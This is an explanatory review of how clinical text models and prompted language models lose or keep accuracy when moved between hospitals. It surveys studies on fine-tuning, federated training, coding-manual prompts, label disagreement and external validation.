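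The study also included two smaller models with extra medical training, and their results show that accuracy can differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to how the hospitals write. When asked whether a report described an intervention, BioMistral-7B nearly always answered no, and it found only 7 of the 596 reports that did. Its accuracy still ranged from 38% at Bridgeport to 78% at Lawrence and Memorial, because fewer of the reports at Lawrence and Memorial described an intervention. Meditron-7B mostly answered yes, so its accuracy was higher at Bridgeport (60%) than at Lawrence and Memorial (21%).

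### Forty-six models and two kinds of note

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models, prompting 46 LLMs to judge whether each of 380 notes showed each of 29 conditions. Of these notes, 180 were admission histories from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and 200 were discharge notes from the Boston database.

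The best models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had F1 scores of 0.725 and 0.722. Results depended heavily on the condition. The Claude and GPT models reached about 0.93 for high blood pressure and 0.77 for drug abuse, while the Llama and Qwen families averaged under 0.20 for drug abuse.

These scores pool the two institutions, so they don't measure how much accuracy a model loses from one to the other. Separate scores would also be hard to interpret, because a medical student labelled the NIH notes, a radiology resident labelled the Boston notes, and no note had labels from both. The student labelled 4% of the NIH patients as having peptic ulcer disease, and the resident labelled 24% of the Boston patients as having it. The patients may have differed that much, discharge notes may mention old ulcers more often, or one annotator may have used a broader definition.

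The researchers checked whether the source of a note helped predict the models' errors. For the models with openly available weights, it made no significant difference to precision once they had adjusted for the condition, the length of the note and the type of model. That is mildly encouraging, but the Boston notes are publicly available, so some models may have trained on them and may score higher there than they would on a new hospital's notes. The same doubt applies to the American test of the Bern system.

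Models with nearly the same F1 also made different kinds of mistake. GPT-4 found 61% of the conditions with a precision of 83%, while Llama 3.1 70B found 79% with a precision of 65%. The balance can also shift between versions of the same model. Qwen 2 72B found 69% of the conditions, while the later Qwen 2.5 72B found only 58%, with somewhat higher precision. A hospital that updates its model could therefore see its case count jump or fall even though its patients, notes and prompt haven't changed.

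Larger models did better, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. All 46 models are now old. Current ones would probably score higher on the same notes and should misread them less often, but that wouldn't show whether the student or the resident had the right definition of peptic ulcer disease.

### Putting the coding manual in the prompt

The NVDRS offers a better test of written rules because abstractors in every state work from one manual. In *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction*, Martin, Feng and Peng (2026) tested how much it helps to give an LLM that manual's rules. They chose 25 circumstances that require some inference, leaving out those that a keyword would usually reveal. They also left out the crisis items, which have two-week limits.

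The researchers gave GPT-5.2 one of two prompts. The short one contained only the circumstance's name and an instruction to answer yes if in doubt. The long one added the manual's definition, its guidance on what to include and exclude, and examples of deaths that should and should not get the code. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on abstractors' codes from a collection of 191,696 suicide narratives. The table shows F1 for some of the circumstances.

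| | Positive examples in training | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-5.2, name only | GPT-5.2, full rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household substance abuse | 18 | not tested | 0.309 | 0.812 |
| Abuse or neglect | 182 | 0.131 | 0.882 | 0.894 |
| Caregiver burden | 322 | 0.496 | 0.954 | 0.901 |
| Other addiction | 1,368 | 0.726 | 0.784 | 0.675 |
| Family relationship problem | 15,726 | 0.884 | 0.797 | 0.858 |
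| Physical health problem | 37,582 | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.800 |
| Depressed mood | 61,249 | 0.839 | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| Average of all circumstances tested | | 0.800 | 0.855 | 0.883 |

Giving GPT-5.2 the written rule for "household substance abuse" raised its F1 from 0.309 to 0.812. Under the manual, the victim must be under 18 and the person using drugs or alcohol must be someone else in the same household. The name alone suggests that any drug use in the home counts, and without the rule GPT-5.2 tended to answer yes whenever a narrative mentioned substance use.

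The instruction to answer yes if in doubt may have lowered the first score. Both scores are imprecise because the circumstance is so rare, and the 95% confidence interval for the higher one runs from 0.630 to 0.917. Most test sets had 100 positive and 100 negative narratives, so a program that always answered yes would score 0.667 on them. A model that answers yes too often could score as low as 0.309 only if its test set had far fewer positives than negatives, so the two scores can be compared with each other but not easily with the rest of the table.

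This one circumstance accounts for most of the average benefit of the full rules. Across the other 24, the average rose only from 0.878 to 0.885. Scores rose for some, including exposure to a disaster (0.830 to 0.942), and fell for others. Martin and colleagues suspect that the manual's examples led the model to reject valid cases that didn't resemble them.

Martin and colleagues therefore tried to predict from the manual which circumstances need the full rules. Their formula adds points for examples that sound positive but should not get the code, such as constant arguing "but no specific incident". It subtracts a point for examples that merely state that the problem is absent. Circumstances with more than two points get the long prompt and the rest get the short one. This mixture averaged 0.893, close to the 0.897 they would have got by picking the better prompt every time. The idea is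 reasonable, since a rule matters most where it departs from ordinary usage. But the formula relies on a hand-picked list of words and a cut-off that they don't explain, and they tested it on only these 25 circumstances.

### Rare circumstances and false alarms

GPT-5.2's biggest lead over RoBERTa was on rare circumstances, for which RoBERTa had few training examples. The most attractive feature of prompting for a health department is that the department can use it to look for circumstances that abstractors have hardly ever coded.

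However, balanced test sets make the task look easier than it is. Only 322 of the 191,696 narratives were positive for caregiver burden. Across all the narratives, a hypothetical model with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would find 306 of the 322 cases and raise about 9,600 false alarms, so only 3% of its positive answers would be right. A test with 100 negative narratives can't rule out this problem. Even if a model got all 100 right, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, which would still mean more than 5,700 false alarms.

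### Had RoBERTa learned the coders' habits?

On the ten circumstances with more than 5,000 positive examples, RoBERTa averaged 0.913 and GPT-5.2 with the full rules averaged 0.899. Most of the differences are small for test sets of 200 narratives. Physical health problems are the clear exception, with RoBERTa at 0.925 and GPT-5.2 at 0.800. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.820 with the same rules and Llama-3 70B scored 0.750, so both also fell short of RoBERTa.

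One explanation is that RoBERTa had learned the abstractors' coding habits. When a narrative mentions that a man had diabetes and chronic back pain, an abstractor has to judge whether his health contributed to his death, and the manual doesn't settle every such case. A model trained on 37,582 positive examples may have learned which illnesses and phrases usually lead an abstractor to enter the code. An LLM given only the manual has to classify these cases without those examples, and the test counts every departure from the abstractors' codes as a mistake.

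What RoBERTa learned could still be correct. Trained abstractors may share a sound understanding of the rule that the manual doesn't fully express, and learning it would help RoBERTa in any state. What it learned would be less useful if it came from the habits of particular offices, or if RoBERTa used a state's stock phrases to guess how often its abstractors enter the code. RoBERTa may also be better at identifying this circumstance because it had so many examples to learn from.

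The study does not settle whether office habits explain RoBERTa's lead, because its training and test narratives came from the same pool and Martin and colleagues give no results by state. Office habits would be a poor explanation if RoBERTa kept its lead in states that had supplied none of its training data. But a lead based on habits common to all states would also persist there, so independent annotators would also have to apply the manual to the narratives on which the models disagree.

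Some of a prompted model's errors are misreadings rather than differences of opinion. In one narrative, a woman "kicked" her boyfriend out after an argument, and he was found dead the next day on the steps of his own home. All the models counted this as an eviction or loss of housing. They probably reacted to the phrase, although the context suggested a quarrel that might have ended within a day. Models newer than GPT-5.2 have since appeared, and a better model could avoid mistakes like this one.

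### Agreement with abstractors

Ranjit and colleagues, whose expert review found many inconsistent codes, also measured how often prompted models agree with abstractors in general. They ran the models on their own computers because the narratives are sensitive. Parker notes that the database's rules forbid storing the narratives in the cloud. Each prompt contained the manual's instructions for one of 50 items, and each test set had equal numbers of deaths coded positive and negative.

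Llama-3-70B agreed with the abstractors 85% of the time, while four smaller models agreed 71% to 79% of the time. Agreement was highest for concrete events, such as whether someone had been playing with a gun (about 97%), and much lower for a history of suicidal thoughts (about 63%) and for mental health problems (about 67%).

Agreement was 82% on an ordinary random sample of narratives, but most circumstances are uncommon, so a program that always answered no would still match most of the codes. Some of the "no" codes also aren't real judgements. Parker points out that many database fields have a single entry for "No, not available, unknown". When a model finds a money problem in a narrative and the field contains that entry, the test counts a disagreement, even though the abstractor may never have decided that the problem was absent.

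Ranjit and colleagues examined 100 of Llama's errors on mental health problems and depressed mood. In 88% of the cases it had missed, only one of the two narratives contained the evidence, so the model may have given too much weight to the lack of evidence in the other. In 70% of its false alarms, it had treated troubles such as debt or family conflict as signs of a mental health problem, which the manual doesn't allow. The prompt included the manual's instructions, so supplying a rule evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Llama gave the same answer 99% of the time when the researchers varied the setting that controls randomness, but its errors show that a consistent answer isn't necessarily correct.

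Ranjit and colleagues then tried rewriting the rules. The model starts with a rough definition and codes some narratives, an expert corrects its mistakes, and the model revises the definition accordingly. This cycle repeats until the model reaches a target accuracy on narratives set aside for checking. They tested the procedure on 12 existing items, starting with only the items' names. Llama agreed with abstractors 80% of the time using the rewritten rules, compared with 75% using the official ones.

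The new rules may be clearer to a language model than a manual written for people. They may also describe what abstractors do, which sometimes differs from the manual's instructions. In that case, the prompt would contain the abstractors' habits, as a fine-tuned model's weights do, and would be wrong wherever abstractors code differently. But a coder in another state could at least read the prompt and identify the sentence that doesn't apply there.

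## What helps when a model has to move to a new site?

Repairing a trained model usually takes more work than rewriting a sentence of a prompt, and the repair has to match the kind of shift that caused the failure. Training a model on the new hospital's abbreviations doesn't correct for a lower rate of disease there, and neither that training nor an adjustment for the disease rate resolves a difference in which patients the two hospitals count as cases.

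| Repair | Shift it addresses | Labels needed from the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting rules | Covariate shift | Enough to reveal the common errors, often 50 or more notes |
| Adjusting outputs | Mainly prevalence shift | Few or none |
| Fine-tuning on local notes | Covariate and prevalence shift; also copies the local labelling rule | Roughly 50 to 300 notes |
| Training on several sources | Covariate shift | None, but every source needs labels |
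| Federated training | Covariate shift, when hospitals can't share notes | None, but every participant needs labels |
| Rewriting notes or hiding the hospital | Covariate shift and confounding by provenance | None |
| Agreeing on a definition and relabelling | Concept shift | All labels that the new definition affects |

### Adjusting rules and outputs

In 1998, researchers tested MedLEE, a rule-based system built for Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York, on 200 chest X-ray reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. It was slightly but measurably worse than physicians at detecting seven conditions. The researchers then changed only how they interpreted the codes MedLEE produced, and could no longer distinguish its performance from the physicians'.

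This worked because MedLEE's coding of the text was separate from the rules that produced the final answer. In a hypothetical example, MedLEE turns "possible infiltrate" into one code for the finding and another for its certainty, and separate rules decide whether that combination counts as pneumonia. If radiologists at the new hospital write "possible" more freely, changing those rules is enough.

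Han, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms*, moved a rule-based system from the Mayo Clinic to Michigan Medicine and the University of Iowa. The system extracts the approach used in a hip replacement (the direction from which the surgeon reached the joint) and the fixation (whether cement holds the implant's parts in place).

At Michigan, a surgical registry already held the correct answers. The unchanged system identified the approach with 96.6% accuracy and the fixation with 95.7%. In 16 of its 17 errors on the approach, it gave no answer. For example, it rejected the phrase "posterior THA precautions", which at Michigan indicates a hip replacement done from behind, because the original rules treated "precautions" as a sign of uncertainty. After the team added local phrases and gave priority to the sections describing the procedure,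 accuracy rose to 99% for the approach and 98% for the fixation.

The Michigan team refined the rules on registry entries for up to 2,062 operations, which required no new annotation. Iowa had no registry, so a nurse reviewed 100 reports, half for refining the rules and half for testing them. The refined system scored 100% for approach, 98% for fixation and 92% for the materials of the joint's bearing surfaces. The fixation score shows very little, because 49 of the 50 test operations used no cement and the system got the other one wrong, so a program that always answered "uncemented" would have scored the same.

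The Iowa team changed the system's default answer for bearing surfaces to suit the local mix of implants. This corrects for prevalence shift, but it will stop working if Iowa's surgeons change implants. Local rules can also cause errors at other sites. Han and colleagues didn't know whether Michigan's changes would lower accuracy at Mayo, and they suggest that experts from all the sites decide which changes belong in the shared version.

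If only prevalence has changed, a hospital can correct the outputs without rewriting rules or labelling notes. Lipton and colleagues' method estimates the new rate from the model's own positive findings. For a yes-or-no label, with r as the share of patients who have the condition:

share flagged = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

In the invented example of two hospitals, the model flagged 585 of Hospital B's 10,000 patients. Its sensitivity is known to be 0.90 and its specificity 0.95, so the estimated rate is r = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which matches the true rate. Hospital B can then lower the model's probabilities or choose a stricter threshold.

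The calculation fails if the wording has changed too. If unfamiliar templates reduced specificity to 0.94, the model would flag 684 patients, and the formula would give a rate of 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. A hospital therefore has to check some labelled notes before trusting the estimate.

### Fine-tuning on local notes

Fine-tuning a model on the new hospital's labelled notes adjusts its weights to fit the local examples, so nobody has to work out which phrases cause the errors.

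Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms*, tested this with CancerBERT, a BERT-type model from the University of Minnesota that extracts eight kinds of detail about breast cancer, such as tumour size and stage. A Mayo Clinic team labelled 161 of the clinic's documents using Minnesota's annotation guideline, so a difference in guidelines can't explain the results.

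On Mayo's test documents, the unchanged model had an F1 of 0.864. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.925, closing about nine tenths of the gap to a model built at Mayo, which had an F1 of 0.932. Fine-tuning used 60% of the labelled documents, or about 97, for training and another 10% for development.

In this comparison, fine-tuning avoided the need to pretrain on about five million Mayo documents, which is a large computing job but needs no annotators. It did not reduce the amount of annotation, because the Mayo model learned from the same labels.

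The gains were uneven. F1 for cancer stage rose from 0.829 to 0.949, and for tumour size from 0.745 to 0.864. For tumour location, F1 fell from 0.709 to 0.601 when the extracted text had to match the label exactly, but rose from 0.759 to 0.786 when any overlap counted. The fine-tuned model apparently found the right passages but marked their boundaries differently from Mayo's annotators. The test set probably contained fewer than 60 mentions of tumour location, so chance could also explain some of these changes.

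The two hospitals' terms for the eight kinds of detail were much more alike than their notes as a whole, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 for the terms and 0.54 for the notes. Sohn and colleagues had found the same pattern in asthma notes but could not check whether similar terms predict successful transfer. Zhou and colleagues could check this roughly, and found that the unchanged model tended to lose less accuracy on details whose terms were more similar (correlation −0.71). This result supports the idea, although it rests on only eight data points.

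The researchers also replaced the key terms in Minnesota's test notes with terms that occurred only in Mayo's. CancerBERT's F1 on these altered notes was 0.616. It did much better on Mayo's real notes, presumably because most of the terms there had appeared in its training data.

### Why pretraining transfers when task models don't

In *Clinically relevant pretraining is all you need*, Bear Don't Walk, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested whether it matters if a hospital's model is pretrained on that hospital's notes or another's. They started with a BERT-type model trained on biomedical articles and made three versions, continuing the pretraining of each on about 255 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The first used intensive care notes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the second used intensive care notes from Columbia in New York, and the third used Columbia notes from all settings.

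The researchers then fine-tuned each version at each hospital for two tasks, assigning common billing codes and identifying social circumstances such as housing. At each hospital, the three versions did about equally well, whether or not they had been pretrained on notes from that hospital. The evidence is better for billing codes, which had thousands of test notes, than for social circumstances in Boston, which had 56.

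This finding is compatible with the earlier results in which models lost accuracy at a new site, because each task model in this experiment was fine-tuned on the hospital's own labelled notes rather than moved from another hospital. Pretraining teaches a model how clinical language works, which is much the same in Boston and New York. Fine-tuning teaches it which text goes with which label, and that can depend on who gets a scan, what counts under the annotation guideline, or local knowledge. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues give the example of a note that names a homeless shelter, which shows that the patient is homeless only to a reader who knows the shelter. They expect that task models will still need local adaptation.

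*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* describes Lang1, a family of language models pretrained on 80 billion tokens of clinical notes and 627 billion tokens of web text. Reading comprehension improved during pretraining, but clinical prediction stayed near chance until the developers fine-tuned the model. A fine-tuned version with one billion parameters reached an average AUC of 0.85 on five clinical tasks. Pretraining on notes made fine-tuning more efficient, so it can reduce the number of labels a hospital needs, though not to zero. The paper also reports that Lang1 generalises across hospital systems, so a fine-tuned model doesn't always fail at a new site.

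### Training on several sources

A hospital with no labeled notes of its own can use a model trained on several other collections of notes. More sources expose the model to more ways of writing the same thing. Lee, Dobbins and colleagues tested this approach in *Transferability of Neural Network Clinical De-identification Systems* (2021). Their task was de-identification, which means finding names, dates, addresses and other identifying details so they can be removed. They used NeuroNER, a neural network whose architecture predates BERT, and three collections from Partners HealthCare in Massachusetts. The table gives F1 scores.

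| Test notes | Trained on the same collection | Trained on one other collection | Trained on both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 0.969 | 0.643 or 0.752 | 0.795 |
| Mixed notes on diabetes patients | 0.940 | 0.644 or 0.735 | 0.786 |
| Psychiatric intake notes | 0.925 | 0.582 or 0.823 | 0.817 |

Training on one outside source gave an F1 that depended heavily on which source it was, while training on two always gave about 0.80. For the psychiatric notes, training on both was slightly worse than training on the better one alone, so the second source mainly protected against choosing a bad one. That protection is still useful because a hospital without labels can't tell which source is better. The mixed notes were the best single source for both other collections, and Lee, Dobbins and colleagues suspect that variety within a collection helps.

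These three collections all came from one health system. A model trained on all three had an F1 of 0.785 on notes from the University of Washington (UW), compared with 0.911 for a model trained on 800 UW notes. The model trained on the three collections found 79% of the identifiers, counting only exact matches, which is far too few for a hospital that wants to release its notes. Some of the loss may have occurred because Partners had replaced the real names and numbers in its notes with realistic fakes, while the UW notes contained real ones.

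Fine-tuning the Partners model on the 800 UW notes gave an F1 of 0.917, only 0.006 better than training on the UW notes alone. Outside sources helped more when local labels were scarce. Reaching 0.90 took about 300 labelled local notes when training from scratch, but only 50 to 150 when starting from the Partners model, depending on note type. Social work notes were an exception and passed 0.80 only when the training set included all 800 UW notes.

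Pooling also carries the risk of confounding by provenance, which the backdoor adjustment addresses.

### Training together without sharing notes

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their notes. In federated training, the notes stay where they are and the model travels:

1. A central server sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own notes and returns the updated weights.
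3. The server averages the weights and sends out the new model.

If a model weight becomes 0.8 after training at one hospital and 0.4 at another (invented numbers), a simple average sets it to 0.6. The hospitals repeat the training and averaging until the model stops improving.

Borger, Mosteiro and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning for Violence Incident Prediction in a Simulated Cross-institutional Psychiatric Setting*, applied federated learning to Dutch psychiatric notes to predict violence on the ward. They simulated two institutions using wards in the psychiatry department in Utrecht, with one ward as institution A and three as institution B.

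| | Trained on A | Trained on B | Federated | Trained on pooled notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all wards | 0.336 | 0.337 | 0.388 | 0.396 |
| AUC, all wards | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| AUC, A's ward only | 0.803 | 0.744 | 0.777 | 0.774 |

Federated training, which averages the models' weights, did almost as well as pooling the data. It is less clear whether it improved on local training. Its F1 was higher, but F1 was calculated at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which affects the score, and its AUC was no better than that of the model trained on A alone. On A's own ward, that model ranked patients better than the federated one. The test set included only 99 violent admissions, and several of the differences in F1 were not statistically significant.

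The simulation also left out most of what makes a real move difficult. The wards all belonged to one department of one hospital. The researchers also trained the paragraph2vec model, which turned text into numbers, on all the notes, including the test notes, which separate institutions could not have done. Menger and colleagues' experiment with Utrecht and Rotterdam is a better guide to how different two real psychiatric hospitals can be.

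This method is harder to use with large language models, because they have billions of weights to send back and forth. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, reduced the data sent by 98.5% by keeping the main model fixed and exchanging only adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify its behaviour. They used Llama and DeepSeek models with eight billion parameters to extract problems, tests, treatments and drugs from notes, and to identify the relations between them.

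Existing annotated data sets stood in for the hospitals. With two data sets, the federated Llama model had an F1 of 0.850 for extracting items from the Boston intensive care notes, against 0.856 for pooled training. With three, the gap was wider, at 0.803 against 0.840. For relations, the federated model scored 0.860 in the two-site test, compared with 0.648 for training at a single site. But the single-site figure averages the scores of a model trained on the Boston notes and one trained on the other data set, so some of the gain comes from comparing with a model tested on data from a site it wasn't trained on.

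Li and colleagues also tested the method on notes from Yale, as an example of a new site with few labels. It beat the other methods there too, but the Yale data were only 291 sentences from four patients' records, too few to represent a health system.

Federated training is a way of training on data from several sources, so it helps with the same kind of shift as other multi-source training and carries the same risk of confounding by provenance. It also doesn't guarantee privacy. Borger and colleagues warn that an attacker might be able to infer details of the training notes from the model.

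### Rewriting notes and hiding the hospital

Other methods try to make a model ignore style without collecting notes from more hospitals. A clinician often sees particular kinds of patient, so a model may learn to treat that clinician's writing style as a sign of the diagnosis. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, use a language model to rewrite each note in the style of every other clinician, keeping the original label. With 1,000 notes and five clinicians, this produces a training set of 5,000 notes in which each diagnosis appears equally often in every style.

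The rewriting can introduce errors. If one clinician always records blood pressure, a language model imitating that clinician may invent a reading. Feder and colleagues therefore give the model more information about the patient, such as vital signs, and examples from similar patients. The method also assumes that the medical content determines the label in the same way at every site, meaning that there is no concept shift.

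Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, measured how much medical content remains after a language model rephrases clinical notes. When they simply asked the model to rephrase the notes, 49% of the medical terms were lost. In their own method, a small medical model first lists the terms whose meaning must not change. This preserved 79% of the terms, compared with 47% for the 2023 method. The two methods were nearly equal when synonyms counted as preserved (73% against 72%), though the new method still added fewer unsupported concepts.

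Training a BERT model on the rewritten notes raised its accuracy at predicting readmission from 0.721 to 0.757, compared with 0.736 for plain rephrasing. Cho and colleagues argue that their approach should help when hospitals differ, but all their notes came from the Boston intensive care database, so they did not test a move to another hospital.

Training on synthetic text has a similar limitation. *Measuring the gap* tested de-identification models trained on synthetic examples. A model trained on 20,000 examples scored an F1 of 0.986 for addresses on text from the same synthetic source, but 0.361 on a collection of clinical notes. A model trained on 10,000 examples scored 0.368 on the clinical notes, so doubling the training set did not help.

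A different approach works on the model's internal representation of a record, the list of numbers from which it makes a prediction. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) train a second classifier to guess the hospital from these numbers, and train the main model to make the guess fail. They also penalise the model if the best way to predict the outcome from the numbers differs between hospitals. The main model minimises

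prediction error + γ × difference between hospitals' best predictors − λ × error in guessing the hospital

where γ and λ set the strength of the two added terms. The minus sign rewards the model when the second classifier guesses wrong.

Zhang and Li trained on three hospital systems and tested on a fourth. The AUC at the fourth rose from 0.819 to 0.842, and performance at the training hospitals didn't fall. A classifier could guess the hospital from the numbers 40% of the time, down from 72%. However, the records were not free text. The paper describes model components for coded events, images and sensor signals, but none for notes. The method also assumes that hospital practice affects the record but not the outcome. This is doubtful for readmission, one of the three outcomes, because a hospital's discharge policy influences who comes back.

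*Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) also uses coded data. For predicting readmission across institutions, an ordinary model had an AUC of 0.51, close to guessing. Hiding the source raised it to 0.54, penalising differences between sources raised it to 0.58, and the paper's own method raised it to 0.62. The upper benchmark, which in such comparisons is usually a model trained on the target hospitals' own data, scored 0.69, so the best method recovered only about three fifths of the loss.

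In the de-identification study, Lee, Dobbins and colleagues tried a method that splits the network's last layer into a part shared by all sources and a part specific to each, then discards the specific part. It scored 0.806 on discharge summaries, slightly above the 0.795 for simple pooling, but did worse than pooling on the mixed notes (0.751 against 0.786) and the psychiatric notes (0.726 against 0.817). Two training sources may have been too few to identify what they had in common. Earlier successes with this method used at least 25.

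### When hospitals disagree about the label

Medical training alone doesn't give physicians a common definition of a condition. In *A reliability study for evaluating information extraction from radiology reports* (1999), Hripcsak, Kuperman and colleagues had 24 physicians from two sites and two specialties judge which conditions were present according to chest X-ray reports. A single physician's reliability averaged 0.80, where 1 is perfect, but ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 depending on the condition. In the 1998 MedLEE test, pairs of physicians disagreed about at least one of the seven conditions in 22% of reports, because they interpreted findings or judged likelihood differently.

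Fine-tuning a model on a new hospital's labels can teach it that hospital's definition of a case, but it can't determine which definition a registry covering several hospitals should use. Suppose Hospital A counts any history of pulmonary embolism as a positive case and Hospital B counts only current clots. Each has 100 patients with a current clot and another 60 with only an old one. If Hospital B fine-tunes A's model on its own labels, the model may learn B's rule perfectly and score very well. A registry that combines the two hospitals' results would still list 160 cases at A and 100 at B, even though both hospitals have the same mix of patients.

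The other fixes don't resolve this difference in labeling either. Training on both hospitals' notes, whether pooled or federated, gives the model contradictory examples. Rewriting a note doesn't change its label. Hiding which hospital a note came from removes the only information that would explain why similar notes have different labels.

People have to choose the definition. Annotators from both hospitals can label the same sample of notes and compare their answers to find the cases they disagree on. They then need to write a rule for those cases, such as whether "Hx PE 2019" counts, and test it on new notes until they all apply it the same way. Someone then has to correct the existing labels, as the reviewers did for part of Ohio's data.

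The successful transfers relied on some of this work. Zhou and colleagues used one annotation guideline at both sites, and Lee, Dobbins and colleagues compared the guidelines for all four of their collections and adjusted the labels before training. Their results show how well fine-tuning and extra sources deal with differences in text once the labels are reasonably consistent, so a hospital that skips this step may not see the same gains.

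How much work relabelling takes depends on what the annotators recorded. If they marked each embolism as current or past, a short program can convert the labels from one definition to the other. If they recorded only yes or no, somebody has to reread every positive note at Hospital A to find which clots were old. If the registry chooses the broader rule, somebody has to look for old clots in Hospital B's negative notes instead, and there are usually far more of those.

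## How should a clinical text model be tested before it is used elsewhere?

Once hospitals have agreed on a definition and corrected their labels, they can test whether a model works at a new site. How useful the test is depends mainly on where its notes come from, and developers have four main choices.

| Test notes | What a good score means | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of the training sites' notes | The model has learned patterns that hold beyond its own training notes | Anything that differs at another site or changes later |
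| Later notes from the same sites | Those patterns have survived recent changes in staff, software and patients | Anything that differs at another site |
| Each training site held out in turn | Models built this way work at sites like these | The intended site may be unlike any of them |
| Notes from the intended site | The model works there at present | Later changes |

### Where the test notes come from

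A random split is the easiest test to arrange. It can show that a model has memorised its training notes, but the hypothetical model that recognised only a hospital's headings would have passed this test with 80% accuracy.

A test on later notes is harder to pass, and one such test showed that readmission prediction at the New York hospital had dropped almost to chance. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues call this temporal validation in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) and count it as external validation, although it involves no new site. Readers therefore have to check whether a paper's external validation included a new site.

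The test should also check calibration, which means comparing predicted probabilities with actual rates. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery from patient data rather than notes. In Great Britain and Ireland, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By 2011 the model was predicting nearly three times as many deaths as occurred, but the AUC had shown no steady decline, so anyone who checked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

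When several hospitals have supplied labelled notes, developers can hold out each hospital in turn. With four hospitals, they train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each has been the test site once. Every round is an external test, so the model gets no help from headings that only the training hospitals use. Developers usually train the final model on notes from all four hospitals, so that exact model has had no external test, but the four scores show how much performance varies between hospitals.

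How much a model's performance varies between groups of patients can matter more than its average performance. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of one COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new group's AUC would probably fall, was 0.63 to 0.87. A hospital that saw only the average would not know that the model might do little better than guessing on its own patients.

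If all the sites used the same annotation guideline, good scores on held-out sites do not show how well the model will work at a hospital with a different rule. Only a test at the intended site can show that, and it should cover every department and note type for which staff plan to use the model. The epilepsy system, for example, did much worse outside the specialist clinic.

All this also applies to prompted language models. The notes developers used to revise the prompt serve as training notes, so testing on them again gives only an internal result.

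### How often do researchers test on another hospital's notes?

In *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer pathology reports*, Shankar, Sundar and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to December 2025 and found nine studies, some of which tested BERT-type models. The best model in each study generally did well, with reported accuracies from 87.7% to 97.4%. Only one study included an external test. Its developers had worked mainly on kidney cancer reports, and the external test used 53 breast cancer reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a research collection.

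Another of the nine used reports from four hospitals in Calgary, but its researchers pooled the reports before splitting them, so every hospital could contribute to both training and testing. Shankar and colleagues classified the test as internal. The distinction between internal and external testing matters because of the risk of confounding by provenance.

*Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, found much the same in 226 studies published between January 2014 and March 2024. Only 21 studies (9%) tested their systems on external notes, 158 did not, and the reviewers couldn't tell for the other 47. Excluding those 47 raises the share to 12%. Almost all the studies that divided their notes did so at random, 161 used notes from a single institution, and none combined notes from more than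 one country.

The figure is higher in some other collections of studies. Of the 28 studies in *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information* from radiology reports (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 8 had external validation. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* reports external validation in 9 of 21 studies of systems that combine language models with explicit rules or knowledge, but it includes tests on any independent data set, whether or not the data came from another hospital. External tests of clinical text models are uncommon by all of these counts, but the proportion varies with the definition and the field.

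Some papers also use "external" loosely. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of AI research on antimicrobial resistance, found that 8.8% of the studies it appraised misused "external validation" or "independent". It suggests that peer reviewers ask where and when the researchers collected the test data, and from what population. Asking the same question about a clinical text model would reveal whether the researchers had pooled notes from different hospitals before splitting them into training and test sets.

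Testing a model on synthetic notes cannot replace testing it on notes from another hospital. In one of the studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.0% on synthetic test cases and 87.7% on real pathology reports. The two scores use different measures, so the drop is not exact, but other models in the study had even larger drops.

### Two sets of labels and two models

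A single score from the new hospital can show that something is wrong, but finding the cause requires at least two sets of labels and a second model for comparison.

Suppose Hospital B wants to use Hospital A's model to find patients who have had a pulmonary embolism. Before anyone sees a score, the two hospitals agree in writing on what counts as a case, including whether they are classifying notes or patients. If they decide after the test, they may be tempted to choose the definition that gives the model a better score.

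One annotator from each hospital then labels the same sample, which should include notes from both. Each first follows their own hospital's usual practice, without seeing the other's labels or the model's. They then use the written definition to settle their disagreements. Hospital B's notes now have both local labels, which its own staff would ordinarily assign, and common labels, which both hospitals accept.

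Hiding the model's answers from annotators matters because those answers can influence the answer key. Shankar and colleagues describe a study that built its key by resolving conflicts between GPT-4o and one human annotator. GPT-4o then agreed with the key 96.1% of the time, and human annotation agreed 95.4% of the time. GPT-4o may have been that accurate, but using its answers to build the key may also have raised its score.

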